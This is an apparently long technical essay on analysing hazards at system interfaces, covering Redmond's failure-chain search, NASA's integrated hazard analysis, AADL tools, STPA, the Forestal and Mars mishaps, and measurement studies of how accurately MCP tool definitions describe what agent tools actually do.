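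Even with the correction, at two minutes each, reviewing the pairs for one system would still take 150 hours, and reviewing the sets of three would take 4,000. The computer in the air-defense example has only four inputs (power, tracks, fire consent and launcher status), which with five guide words give 20 single failures and 150 pairs. An analyst could review all of those, then examine sets of three only where they affect the arm or fire command.

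### Deciding when to stop

A search also needs a limit on chain length, because a failure can pass through any number of systems. Redmond reasons that each additional event makes a chain less likely, so every chain beyond some length must be Improbable. He sets the limit at five events when the combination of two Frequent events is rated less likely than Frequent.

This works for the most optimistic of his four tables. It fails for another table that also meets his condition, because in that table Remote combined with Frequent gives Remote, so a chain of Frequent events never becomes Improbable, however long it is. For his two more conservative tables, he sets the limit at four events more than the number of Frequent events in the whole system of systems. This limit also fails, because in both tables Remote combined with Probable gives Remote. An analyst should therefore test the limit against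 the table in use before relying on it.

Even a correct limit applies to each chain separately, not to all of them together. If every system can pass a failure to ten others, 10,000 chains of four links start from a single system. Suppose each chain has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a mishap. Each is Improbable, but their combined probability could be as high as 10,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 200, which is Occasional. The true figure would be lower if some chains tend to fail together. The official who accepts the remaining risk needs an estimate of this total, so the analyst has to know roughly how many chains the search left out.

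### NASA's integrated hazard analysis

NASA faced a similar problem in its Constellation program, which aimed to return astronauts to the Moon. The program had to combine a crew capsule, a launch vehicle, spacesuits, and ground and mission operations. Morris and Massie, in *The Integrated Hazard Analysis Integrator*, define an integrated hazard as an event or condition that multiple systems, elements or subsystems cause or control. A hazard that begins in one system therefore counts as integrated if its safeguards depend on several others.

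Redmond traces failed messages, whereas NASA's method traces hazard controls. As Morris and Massie explain in *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, the analyst first lists the functions that must work and those that must not, with the hazard controls for each. The analyst then traces each control through the systems that support it, such as power, data handling and software, to check that controls meant to be independent remain so. Finally, the analyst looks for single events that would defeat most or all of the controls.

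In one of their examples, a spacecraft loses power and can then no longer control which way it points. The danger appears in the guidance system, but the cause is in the power system, so an analysis of either one alone could miss the connection. They also ask whether a power system that sheds load in an emergency might switch off several controls for the same hazard at once. Each protective response has to act before the harm occurs, so a backup that takes ten seconds to start can't prevent a collision that is five seconds away.

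In the air-defense example, "launch a missile while someone is in front of the launcher" is a function that must not work. Its controls appear to include the operator's consent and the status on the screen. Both pass through the computer, the hub of the system. NASA's method would make this shared weakness obvious, while Redmond's search might list it as several separate chains. NASA's method would also include the power unit, which Redmond's missile defense case leaves out.

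Under Constellation's guidelines, analysts identified hazards in the first design cycle, causes by the system definition review, and controls by the preliminary design review. They then outlined how to verify the controls at the critical design review. Morris and Massie advise against using methods based on component failure as the main tool, because a hazard can arise even when every component works as designed.

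Morris and Massie don't report how many hazards the method found, so their results can't be compared directly with Redmond's 364. In *A Case Study of Measuring Process Risk for Early Insights*, Layman, Basili and colleagues (2011) analyzed 154 hazard reports from the same program, but these came from three flight hardware systems, not the program-wide analysis. For a later exploration program, the chief engineer requested an independent assessment of the integrated hazard process, which became NASA's *Review of Exploration Systems Development (ESD) Integrated Hazard Development Process*. The reviewers' task included looking for missed causes and hazards, a kind of check that would also benefit Redmond's technique.

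### Automated propagation through an architecture model

Later methods trace failures through a model that engineers may already have built for design work. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a notation for describing a system's components and how they connect. An extension, the Error Model Annex, lets engineers add types of error to the model and specify how errors spread and which components should detect, report and manage them. According to *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, one annotated model can support automated safety, reliability and security analyses, which keeps their results consistent.

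An architecture model also reduces the name-matching problem, because engineers connect an output directly to an input and the software doesn't have to infer the connection from the text. But engineers who write the propagation rules by hand can still omit one, as Redmond did for false status messages.

A different extension, the Safety Annex, removes the need for separate rules. Engineers model how each component normally behaves and add the faults it could have. A model checker, software that examines the behaviors a model allows, then works out the effects. *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* describes how the tool follows errors from their source to the system's top-level safety properties. If the computer's model copies the launcher's status to the display, the tool can find that a stuck sensor leads to a false display, even if no one has written that link.

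Engineers have applied this approach to aircraft. *AADL-Based safety analysis using formal methods applied to aircraft digital systems* reports that the tool can list all applicable combinations of faults that lead to a failure condition. This is a considerable advantage over reviewing thousands of pairs by hand. However, the tool considers only the faults and connections in the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that the launcher's sensor sticks, or the maintainer who relies on the display, the tool will not find the hazard.

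The main obstacle is that behavioral models are hard to build. Redmond chose simple links because an accurate model of a system as complex as Aegis might never exist, even for training. A program that already maintains an architecture model has good reason to use the automated tools. A program that combines older systems from several suppliers will probably have to start with links like Redmond's, then build detailed models only for the systems in the most serious chains.

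## Checking the analysis for what it missed

An analyst can fill in every table and still overlook a hazard, so the work ends with a review. Someone who did not do the analysis should review it, starting with the interface documents, because a flow that the analyst skipped will also be missing from the chart and the worksheets.

### Five checks

The order of the checks matters because someone who began with the worksheets could confirm that all 55 prompts have answers without noticing that a twelfth flow had no prompts.

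| Check | How the reviewer does it | Possible finding in the air-defense example |
|---|---|---|
| Every documented flow is on the chart | Take each flow in the ICDs and look for its cell | The launcher's self-test command has no cell |
| Someone can defend every blank cell | Read the reason and the name beside each "none" | Radar to launcher is "none" because no cable connects them |
| Every prompt has an answer or a reason for closing it | Look for empty rows and for "not applicable" | The analyst closed "late" for launcher status because the ICD has no latency limit |
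| Every hazard leads to a control, and every control to a test | Follow the hazard to a requirement, then to a test result | The IRS has an age limit for fire commands, but nobody has sent the launcher an old one |
| The analysis names the document versions it used | Compare them with the current baselines | A later revision raised the number of missiles from four to eight |

Software can match flows to cells and compare revision numbers, but judging the reasons takes people who know the equipment. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson expects expert reviewers, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most of the safety-related errors in specifications.

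A reviewer who doesn't have time to reread every row can check a random sample. If the analyst wrongly dismissed four of the 75 or so deviations in the air-defense worksheets, a random sample of 20 rows would include at least one of the four about 72% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect a careless analysis, but it will not find every error, so the reviewer should still read all the rows for the arm and fire commands.

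Each control needs an owner as well as a requirement. In the HAZOP procedure that Redmond reproduces, the team assigns each corrective action to a person and schedules it, checks progress at set intervals and records the closure on the worksheet. Leveson warns that a safety engineer who only keeps a log of hazards will have little effect on the design. Designers are unlikely to read volumes of hazard analysis to find the part about their component, so she wants the safety information in the specifications they already use.

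A reviewer who checks only that a control exists can also miss that it works badly. In July 1967, a fire on the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* killed 134 people off the coast of Vietnam. According to *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States* (Stewart, 2004), investigators later tested ten of the ship's firefighting foam stations without warning the crew. One produced foam after 17 seconds and seven took 30 to 45 seconds, but one took four minutes and one produced none. The first bomb had exploded 94 seconds after the fire began.

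Comparing document versions will not reveal every change, as the earlier example of the launcher's automatic retry showed. Leveson notes that accidents often happen after a change to a system or its surroundings breaks an assumption in the original hazard analysis. Suppose the analyst assumed that nobody would stand within 50 meters of the launcher during an engagement. If the army later puts a maintenance tent 30 meters away, the analysis is wrong even though no ICD has changed. Analysts should therefore list their assumptions where anyone planning a change can find them.

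None of these checks shows how many hazards remain. A program can get a rough estimate if two people analyze the same flows independently. Suppose analyst A finds 12 hazards, analyst B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's hazards, which suggests that B finds about half of all there are. Since B found 10, the total would be about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different hazards, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely when they work from the same documents.

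### Hazards that no interface document describes

Redmond's search for chains of failures covers only one class of hazard in connected systems, the interface hazard, which he limits to failures that pass over a *defined* interface. He describes four other classes (proximity, resource, reconfiguration and interoperability hazards) and thinks each will probably need its own method. Some of these count as interface hazards under the broader definition given earlier, but an analysis that starts from documents can still miss them.

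A proximity hazard arises when one system harms another by some means other than a defined interface. Redmond lists electromagnetic energy, the heat or gas from rocket exhausts, and projectiles as likely causes. The harm can be obvious damage or something subtle, such as noise that corrupts a data signal. The radar's effect on the launcher's firing circuit is a proximity hazard. A reviewer who accepts the lack of a cable between those two elements as a reason for the blank cell will pass a dangerous design.

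The reviewer can instead ask about specific physical effects. With five effects (radio energy, heat, exhaust, vibration and debris) and 20 off-diagonal cells, the air-defense chart would need 100 short answers. Each answer should include a distance, because the launcher can move. Redmond points out that a distance that is safe for a rocket motor's ignition may be far too short for a radio transmission.

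His real-life example of a proximity hazard is the *Forrestal* fire. He writes that a jet was landing when the ship's radar caused a short circuit in the aircraft and released a weapon, which struck an armed and fueled aircraft on the deck. The Navy's investigators instead found that a stray electrical signal ignited a Zuni rocket on an F-4B Phantom fighter, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*. Cox (2017), the command's director, explains in his history *H-008-6* that the Phantom was waiting on deck for the next launch and that the rocket fired as the pilot switched from external to internal power. The Naval Safety Command likewise attributes the rocket's firing to a power surge during the switch.

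Redmond's source was a 1995 report from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. *Was it the Radar?*, a two-part article published by In Compliance Magazine in 2025, quotes the radar story from what appears to be the same report and shows that later engineering texts also blamed the radar. The Navy's investigators had considered that explanation. According to the article, the main radar beams pointed away from the aircraft, and the pilot testified that the rocket fired at the moment he switched power. The deck was not set up to receive a landing aircraft.

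The Navy's account is much better supported. Stewart reports that the investigating board read roughly 1,900 statements from 136 people and had film from a deck camera with a clock in the picture. But the crew pushed the Phantom overboard during the fire, so investigators had to reconstruct the electrical fault from tests on similar aircraft and launchers.

On this evidence, the *Forrestal* fire fits Redmond's definition of an interface hazard better than that of a proximity hazard. Power and firing signals reached the rocket launcher through the same connector. According to In Compliance Magazine, tests on other Phantoms reproduced voltage surges there during the power switch, and a surge could jump from the power line to the firing line. The Navy's engineers had considered an accidental launch on deck impossible because the design had six interlocks. Three were cockpit controls, which could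 not stop a surge that reached the firing line at the launcher. The deck crew had disabled two more by removing the safety pin and plugging in the connector before the aircraft reached the catapult.

A cable failure matrix for that connector would have included a short between the two lines. Cox also quotes the board's opinion that outdated technical documentation of ordnance and aircraft equipment contributed to the accidental firing. Radio energy is still a real danger, but the *Forrestal* accident is poor evidence of it.

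Resource hazards arise when systems share too little of a resource, or when two systems try to use the same part of it. In one of Redmond's examples, drones go out of control because too many share the same radio bandwidth. In another, an automated system assigns two aircraft to the same airspace.

Every interface record can be correct even when the interfaces together demand more of a shared resource than it can supply. Suppose the radar's tracks and the launcher's commands share a network that can carry 1,000 messages a second. If the radar sends ten messages a second for each aircraft, 60 aircraft need 600 messages a second, leaving capacity for 400 others. With 110 aircraft, the radar alone needs 1,100, and the fire command may have to wait. An analyst who asked what could make the fire command late would be unlikely to name the number of aircraft without knowing about the shared network.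 A separate table for each shared resource, listing every user's worst-case demand and the sum, would reveal the problem.

A reconfiguration hazard arises while systems join, leave or change control. In Redmond's example from missile defense, one command center puts an interceptor into a maintenance state. Another center then detects a threat, takes control of the interceptor and tries to launch it without knowing what state it is in. Each center's interface with the interceptor may have no fault. Separate N-squared charts for the two arrangements would not show the hazard, because it exists only during the handover and shortly afterward. The analyst can include it by treating the handover as a flow whose content is the interceptor's state. Considering what happens if that flow is late then leads to the case in which the new center takes control before it knows the state.

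In an interoperability hazard, the receiver interprets a message in a way the sender did not intend, and neither system needs to fail. Redmond mentions coordinate systems in which zero degrees can mean true north, magnetic north or due east, so the earlier mistake over the radar's bearings belongs in this class. Different versions of the same system can also cause it. For example, an army might upgrade half its launchers so that a "hold" message cancels a countdown in progress, while on the older launchers it only prevents new ones. An operator who sent "hold" to both would expect the same result.

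Interface documents are more useful against interoperability hazards than against the other three classes, because a complete record describes what the data mean. But an ICD may match only one of the versions in service, so the reviewer should list the software version installed at each end of the interface and the version of the document.

### When the software departs from the document

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 even though the interface document specified the right units. *metric conversion* (2000), a mailing-list post, reproduces the mishap investigation board's finding that ground software called Small Forces had used English units for thruster data. The software wrote its results to a file that engineers used to model the spacecraft's trajectory, and the interface documentation required metric units in that file.

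A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. If a thruster firing produced an impulse of 100 newton-seconds, the file should have contained 100, but software that worked in pound-seconds would have written about 22.5. A receiving program would have no obvious reason to reject 22.5, because a smaller firing could produce that value. In SHARD's terms, this is a wrong value that the receiver cannot detect.

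An analyst who reviewed only the document would have found the unit field complete and correct. Finding the error required comparing the document with the software's output. NASA (2009) reports that neither the programmers nor the testers properly used the interface specification to make sure the software was compatible, and that the board found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. A NASA release carried by SpaceNews lists eight contributing factors, including the lack of complete end-to-end verification and inconsistent communications and training.

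The team had another chance to catch the error during the flight. Several anomalies were signs of a software problem, but NASA explains that team members did not recognize it because they did not understand the spacecraft's design well enough and communicated too poorly. An analyst may not be able to rely on operators to detect a bad value, since they may see the symptoms for months without connecting them to an interface.

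For each safety-critical flow, the reviewer should ask for a test in which engineers enter a known value at one end and read it at the other. They should work out the expected result from the ICD. If they took it from the sending software, any error in that software could appear in both the expected and actual results, and the test would pass. In the air-defense example, engineers could place a reflector at a surveyed point due east of the radar and check that the launcher turns toward it. This would also catch a disagreement over what "bearing" means.

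The board's first report, NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), also contained recommendations for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land about three weeks later. NASA lost that spacecraft too, apparently from a quite different cause.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

The Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, explain that the sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software engineers had also decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. By Leveson and Thomas's account, the program treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

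Leveson and Thomas use such accidents to argue against methods that divide a system into parts, analyze each separately and combine the results. Those methods work only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, if feedback loops and other indirect interactions do not matter, and if analysts can examine interactions in pairs. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical systems, but they think software has made systems too complex for the assumptions to hold. They include HAZOP in this criticism. The criticism also applies to a flow-by-flow review, because the analyst examines one pair of elements at a time.

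The Polar Lander is a fairly weak example against guide words. If an analyst had listed the touchdown signal as a flow and applied "early" to it, they would next have asked what the software does when the signal arrives before the landing. It is harder to say whether they would have thought of the unfolding legs as a cause.

Another of their examples is harder to answer. On a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him, as instructed, and fired a dummy missile. The designers had written the software to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was poorly positioned. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot's command was correct and on time, so no guide word applied to it would have described what went wrong. Pumfrey's preliminary question, whether a flow is safe when everything works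 as intended, might have exposed the hazard. But the analyst would have had to know about the substitution, which was part of the receiver's behavior and could easily have been missing from the ICD.

STPA instead starts from control actions, the commands one part of a system uses to control another. The analyst asks in what circumstances each action would be unsafe, considering four types of unsafe control action.

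| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the air-defense system | Closest SHARD guide word |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide an action that safety requires | The computer does not disarm the missile after the operator cancels | Omission, but only if the list includes a disarm command |
| The controller provides an action that is unsafe in the circumstances | The computer sends a fire command, as designed, with a friendly aircraft in the missile's path | Commission, if the analyst counts an intended command |
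| The controller provides an action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer sends the fire command after the operator has withdrawn consent | Early or late |
| The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The launcher's control board leaves current in the firing circuit after a launch | None directly |

Much of this overlaps with SHARD, but there are useful differences. The original list of eleven flows has no disarm command, so an analyst who applied guide words only to those flows would never ask about its omission. An analyst using STPA asks what safety requires, and so may find a command that the designers left out. STPA also covers how long an action lasts. However, none of the four types is specifically about wrong values, which the analyst considers later, when asking why a controller would take an unsafe action.

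At that stage, the analyst needs the information in the interface records. Suppose the analyst asks why the computer would arm a missile while soldiers are reloading the launcher. The computer might be using a status message from before the reloading began. To find this, the analyst has to know that the message has no time stamp and that the ICD sets no limit on its age. An arrow labeled "status" on a control structure diagram does not show either fact. The analyst also needs to know the data's units and accuracy, and what the computer does when messages stop.

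Leveson's own work supports this reply. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, she writes that the most challenging problems in building complex systems arise in the interfaces between components, and her specification format includes interface descriptions as well as models of each component's behavior. Her objection is better read as an argument about where to start. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while the system is still a concept, when there may be no ICD to review. The analyst can then use the control actions STPA identifies to decide which interface records to ask for.

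A reviewer can check each analysis against the other. Every unsafe control action should have a matching row in the flow worksheets. If a row is missing, the cause may be a missing flow or a command that is dangerous even when it arrives as intended. The flow worksheets should also supply causes for the unsafe actions. Power losses and shorts between wires deserve particular attention because a control structure diagram usually leaves them out.

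### Direct comparisons of the methods

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and FMECA (failure modes and effects criticality analysis), a method based on component failures. They claim that in all of these evaluations STPA found every causal scenario the other methods found, and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They add that STPA took much less time and money, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know had happened.

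These are strong claims from people with a stake in the method, which Leveson created. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA. Engineers who were disappointed by the method may have been less likely to present there, so a perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. The cases with a concealed accident are more persuasive, because the analysts could not work toward an answer they already knew. But finding the cause of one accident doesn't show how many other hazards the analysts missed.

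The comparisons they list also do little to settle the choice between STPA and an interface review. SHARD was developed from HAZOP, but a HAZOP team may not have complete interface records or a chart with a reason for every blank cell. A weak result for HAZOP could come as easily from poor interface information as from the guide words.

A program that has to choose between the two methods could run a small trial on one subsystem. One pair of engineers would start from the control actions and another from the interface records. Both pairs would have the same documents and the same number of hours, and neither would see the other's results. The number of hazards that only one pair found would be more useful than either pair's total. The earlier estimate from overlapping lists needs care here, because methods that find different kinds of hazard will produce lists that overlap less, which makes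 the estimate of hazards still missing too high. If each pair found serious hazards that the other missed, the program would have good reason to pay for both analyses on its safety-critical functions.

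## What a language model's tool definition states, and how often it is right

An agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, for example to look up an address, send an email or delete a file. The model can't see a tool's code, so it relies on the tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a schema (a machine-readable list of input fields and their types) and sometimes a few labels about the tool's effects. An analyst reviewing the boundary between an agent and a tool would probably start from this definition, much as one reviewing the launcher would start from its ICD.

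The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol through which servers offer tools to agents. In 2026, several research groups published large-scale measurements of MCP tool definitions.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

An MCP server runs the tools, and a client connects the server to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol revision dated July 28, 2026, sets out how a call works:

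1. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns their definitions.
2. The model reads the definitions, chooses a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool.
4. The server returns a result or an error, which the client passes to the model.

A server can change its list of tools at any time. It should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, but it is not required to. It can also set how long clients may reuse a stored list, which is five minutes in one example. An agent may therefore act on a definition that the server has already replaced.

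If a call fails, the server can return a message that helps the model correct its input, such as a reminder that a departure date must be in the future. The message has no dedicated field to show whether the tool changed anything before it failed.

The July revision also removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server can no longer use the connection to relate one call to the next. The server now gives the model an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model has to include in later calls. If the model sends the wrong identifier, the call could still be valid but add an item to the wrong basket.

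### What the protocol requires and leaves open

| Part of the definition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name | Should be unique within the server and no longer than 128 characters |
| Description | Explains what the tool does, with no required contents |
| Input schema | Must be a valid schema, even for a tool with no inputs |
| Output schema | Optional, but results must match it if the server provides one |
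| Annotations | Optional labels on the tool's behavior |

The schema rules are the strictest part of a tool definition. A client can automatically check that an input is a whole number or that a required field is present. A 2026 change, *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, also lets a schema set conditions, such as requiring a reason whenever the caller asks for permanent deletion.

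The four behavioral annotations date from the March 2025 revision. A post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the default values that apply when a server omits an annotation.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change anything | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may do more than add data, for example by deleting it | True |
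| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with outside systems or people | True |

A client that applies these cautious defaults will assume that an unlabeled tool may destroy data and is unsafe to call twice. For that client, a missing annotation is less dangerous than a wrong one, such as a read-only label on a tool that deletes files.

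All four annotations are hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page for programmers, warns that they may not describe a tool's behavior faithfully. Clients must not trust the annotations unless they trust the server. Unlike the parties to an ICD, a tool's author can write any annotation without agreement from those who will rely on it. By March 2026 there were five proposals for new annotations, so the set may grow.

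Like an MCP tool definition, a document in OpenAPI, a common format for describing web interfaces, combines schemas with prose, but it has two advantages for a hazard analyst. It can list the possible responses to each operation, including errors, with a schema for each. It also gives each operation's HTTP method, which has a meaning defined by the HTTP standard. A GET request should not ask for any change, and repeating a DELETE request should have the same intended effect as sending it once. All MCP tools use the same kind of call, so an agent has to get this information from annotations or prose. OpenAPI has no standard field for latency or partial failure either, and a developer can still write a GET operation that deletes data.

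### The definition of delete_record

The invented tool below deletes a customer's record from a company's database and can keep a backup for a limited time.

```json
{
  "name": "delete_record",
  "description": "Delete a customer record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "record_id": { "type": "string" },
      "keep_backup_for": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 90 }
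    },
    "required": ["record_id"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "deleted": { "type": "boolean" } },
    "required": ["deleted"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true, "idempotentHint": true }
}
```

A definition this short is realistic. PAIML's programming tutorial *Type-Safe Tool Annotations* includes a similar tool with a four-word description, the same two labels, and a result that confirms only the deletion.

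The next table compares the definition with the interface record, the list of fields that an analyst fills in for each flow.

| Field of the record | Where a tool definition can hold it | What delete_record provides |
|---|---|---|
| Source | No field | Nothing about who may call the tool |
| Destination | Name | A name that another server could also use |
| Content | Schema for structure, prose for meaning | Two inputs and one output, with no explanation |
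| Units | Prose | Nothing |
| Range | Schema | 0 to 90 for the backup period |
| Accuracy | Prose | Nothing, though an exact identifier needs none |
| Rate | No field | Nothing |
| Latency | No field | Nothing |
| Ordering | Prose | Nothing |
| Initial state | Prose | Nothing |
| Behavior on loss | Annotation, in part | A label that repeating the call is safe |
| Behavior on invalid data | Schema for what counts as invalid | Types and range, but not whether the identifier exists |
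| Preconditions | Schema for combinations of inputs, prose for everything else | Nothing |

The schema lets the server reject a call that has no record identifier or asks for a 400-day backup, but it doesn't specify that the backup period is in days. If the model assumes days and the server counts hours, a request for 30 gives the company 30 hours instead of 30 days to notice a mistaken deletion. The protocol's examples also rely on prose for units. One weather tool returns the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and in the Celsius tool only a short note on the field shows the unit.

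Side effects and most preconditions also have to be described in prose. Deleting the record might also delete the customer's invoices, and the company might allow a deletion only after the customer has closed the account. The schema describes only the form of the call, so it can't express either of these facts about the state of the database.

The tool definition format has no field for latency or partial failure, so they appear only if a developer thinks to mention them in the description. If the client stops waiting after 10 seconds and the deletion takes 15, the agent reports a failure, and the record disappears five seconds later. If the server deletes the record and then fails while deleting the invoices, neither "deleted: true" nor an error would show that the record is gone but invoices remain.

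The gaps are much the same as those in the ICD's record for the fire command, which did not specify the behavior on loss or some of the preconditions. The tool definition also describes only the interface between the agent and the server, while the harm occurs at the interface between the server and the database. An analyst would need a separate description of that second interface.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

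For *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sources in March 2025. They extracted tool descriptions and code, then had the language model gpt-4o-mini look for problems in each description and its code and sort them into categories. They mapped the results to documentation standards, which gave 18 categories. The counts below are the most relevant to interface work.

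| Problem | Count |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| Wrong meaning for an input | 3,449 |
| No description of return values | 3,093 |
| No conditions for when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| No description of an input | 1,285 |
| Behavior that the description leaves out | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Described behavior that does not exist | 572 |
| Wrong type for an input | 203 |

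Wrong meanings outnumber wrong types by 17 to 1, as one would expect if schemas keep types correct and leave meaning to prose. Repeated names are a lesser problem because, under the protocol, each tool's name should be unique within its server. Names can still repeat across servers, so an agent connected to two servers may find a tool named "search" on each and have to choose between them by their descriptions.

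The counts are uncertain because Wang and colleagues sometimes treat them as counts of servers and sometimes as counts of cases. The problem affects 32% of servers if each wrong meaning represents one server, and a smaller share if a server can contribute several cases. They also report no check of the model's labels against human judgment.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did check their labels in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a study of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in an existing research dataset. Their program, DCIChecker, gathers the code that a tool runs, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers disagree, a third query decides.

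DCIChecker found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers, or 35%. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. The rate is 11.2% among the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare with their code; the other 2,170 had none. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the sample but had 60.3% of the inconsistent tools.

These are four of the cases that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand:

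| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| An order to a financial exchange, after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Conversion of a PDF file on the user's own computer | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| An echo of the user's message | Adds a secret key to the reply |

The exchange order is the closest to a weapons hazard. The tool is described as asking for approval, but its code contains no such step, so a careful agent might choose it for a safeguard it lacks. In SHARD's terms, an order placed without approval is a commission, like a fire command issued without the operator's consent.

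About three-quarters of the flagged tools had a mismatch in their main function, and the rest had undeclared side effects. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. An analyst should therefore check a description for false claims as well as omissions.

To measure DCIChecker's accuracy, people reviewed a random sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools and found eight false alarms and five misses. Shi and colleagues report that 96% of flagged tools really were inconsistent (precision) and that the program flagged 97.5% of inconsistent tools (recall).

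The recall figure is too high for the full dataset, because unflagged tools are far more common there than in the sample. If DCIChecker missed 2.5% of the 15,123 unflagged tools that had descriptions, it missed about 378:

- Correctly flagged: 1,907 × 0.96 ≈ 1,831
- Missed: 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378
- Recall: 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The sample contains only five misses, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from just under 70% to over 90%. Under the central estimate, about 13% of described tools are inconsistent, slightly above the published rate.

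The same work gives a reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' counts. When Shi and colleagues asked their model only whether each pair was inconsistent, it found all the real inconsistencies in the sample of 400 but wrongly flagged about 26% of the consistent tools. Among 100 ordinary tools with descriptions, that would mean about 13 correct flags and 23 false ones. Wang and colleagues also asked a model to find problems, and theirs was smaller and older. Their totals are probably too high, though their ranking of problems may still be informative.

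Checking only the code is not enough to find these errors. Semgrep, which scans code for security flaws, flagged only 5 of the 197 confirmed inconsistencies in the sample. Code can be correct even when its label is wrong, as when a tool that looks up exchange rates is labeled a weather tool.

### Valid schemas and missing annotations

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested whether published definitions are well formed. The official registry listed 7,258 servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a large software library. Afsar drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The opening exchange of messages succeeded for 195 servers and failed for 150. Another 53 needed credentials, and two were unavailable.

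The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. None had a fatal schema violation, such as a missing schema or an invalid type. Such faults are therefore rare, though a sample of this size can't exclude them in up to about 1.5% of working servers. Only seven tools had no description, compared with 11.3% of the tools in Shi and colleagues' Python servers. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realize that a common Python toolkit takes a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a tool without that comment has no description.

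Annotations were much less common. Afsar found no annotations on 1,626 tools (58.8%). Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found a much lower figure, with only 26% of tools having no annotations. They took a snapshot of the same registry on July 27, 2026, and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 servers returned lists, which contained 98,291 tools.

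| Tools counted | Share without annotations |
|---|---|
| Afsar, hand-picked local servers | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random local servers | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote servers that responded | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 47.2% |

One publisher accounts for most of the difference. It supplied 44,227 of the remote tools, or 45%, and set all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share of unannotated remote tools rises to 47.2%.

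The remaining gap of about 12 points could reflect a real difference between local and remote servers, but much of it could also be chance. One server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, or 11% of the total. Since his servers annotated either everything or nothing, a different choice by that one developer would have moved the result by 11 points. Together, the two studies suggest that roughly half of tools have no annotations, excluding the largest publisher. The lower figure for hand-picked servers shows that well-known examples don't represent the rest.

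An annotation is also weak evidence that someone thought carefully about the tool. The large publisher appears to use a template, and one combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) accounts for 39.9% of all the remote tools. Without that publisher, the combination's share falls to 7.3%. The destructive label is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Just 12.9% of tools had a usable value for it, and only 3.1% were labeled as able to destroy something.

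Afsar checked the form of schemas, and Trofimov and Novikov counted the labels that were present, but neither study checked whether the definitions were true. Shi and colleagues did check this by comparing the code with names, schemas and descriptions, but they did not include annotations. None of the four studies measured how often a tool with a read-only label changes data, which an analyst would most like to know before relying on the label.

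Together, the results support a distinction between a well-formed definition and a correct one. The order tool that skips approval could pass an automatic check of its types and required fields, and an agent could call it without an error, but the user could still lose money on an order they never approved. A definition can also be accurate but leave out an important effect, as when "Delete a customer record" describes a tool that also deletes ten years of invoices.

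### Failures across several calls

Undeclared effects matter more when an agent combines several calls. Trofimov and Novikov show how each call can work correctly while the workflow fails. In their example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that it can't get a refund for the flight.

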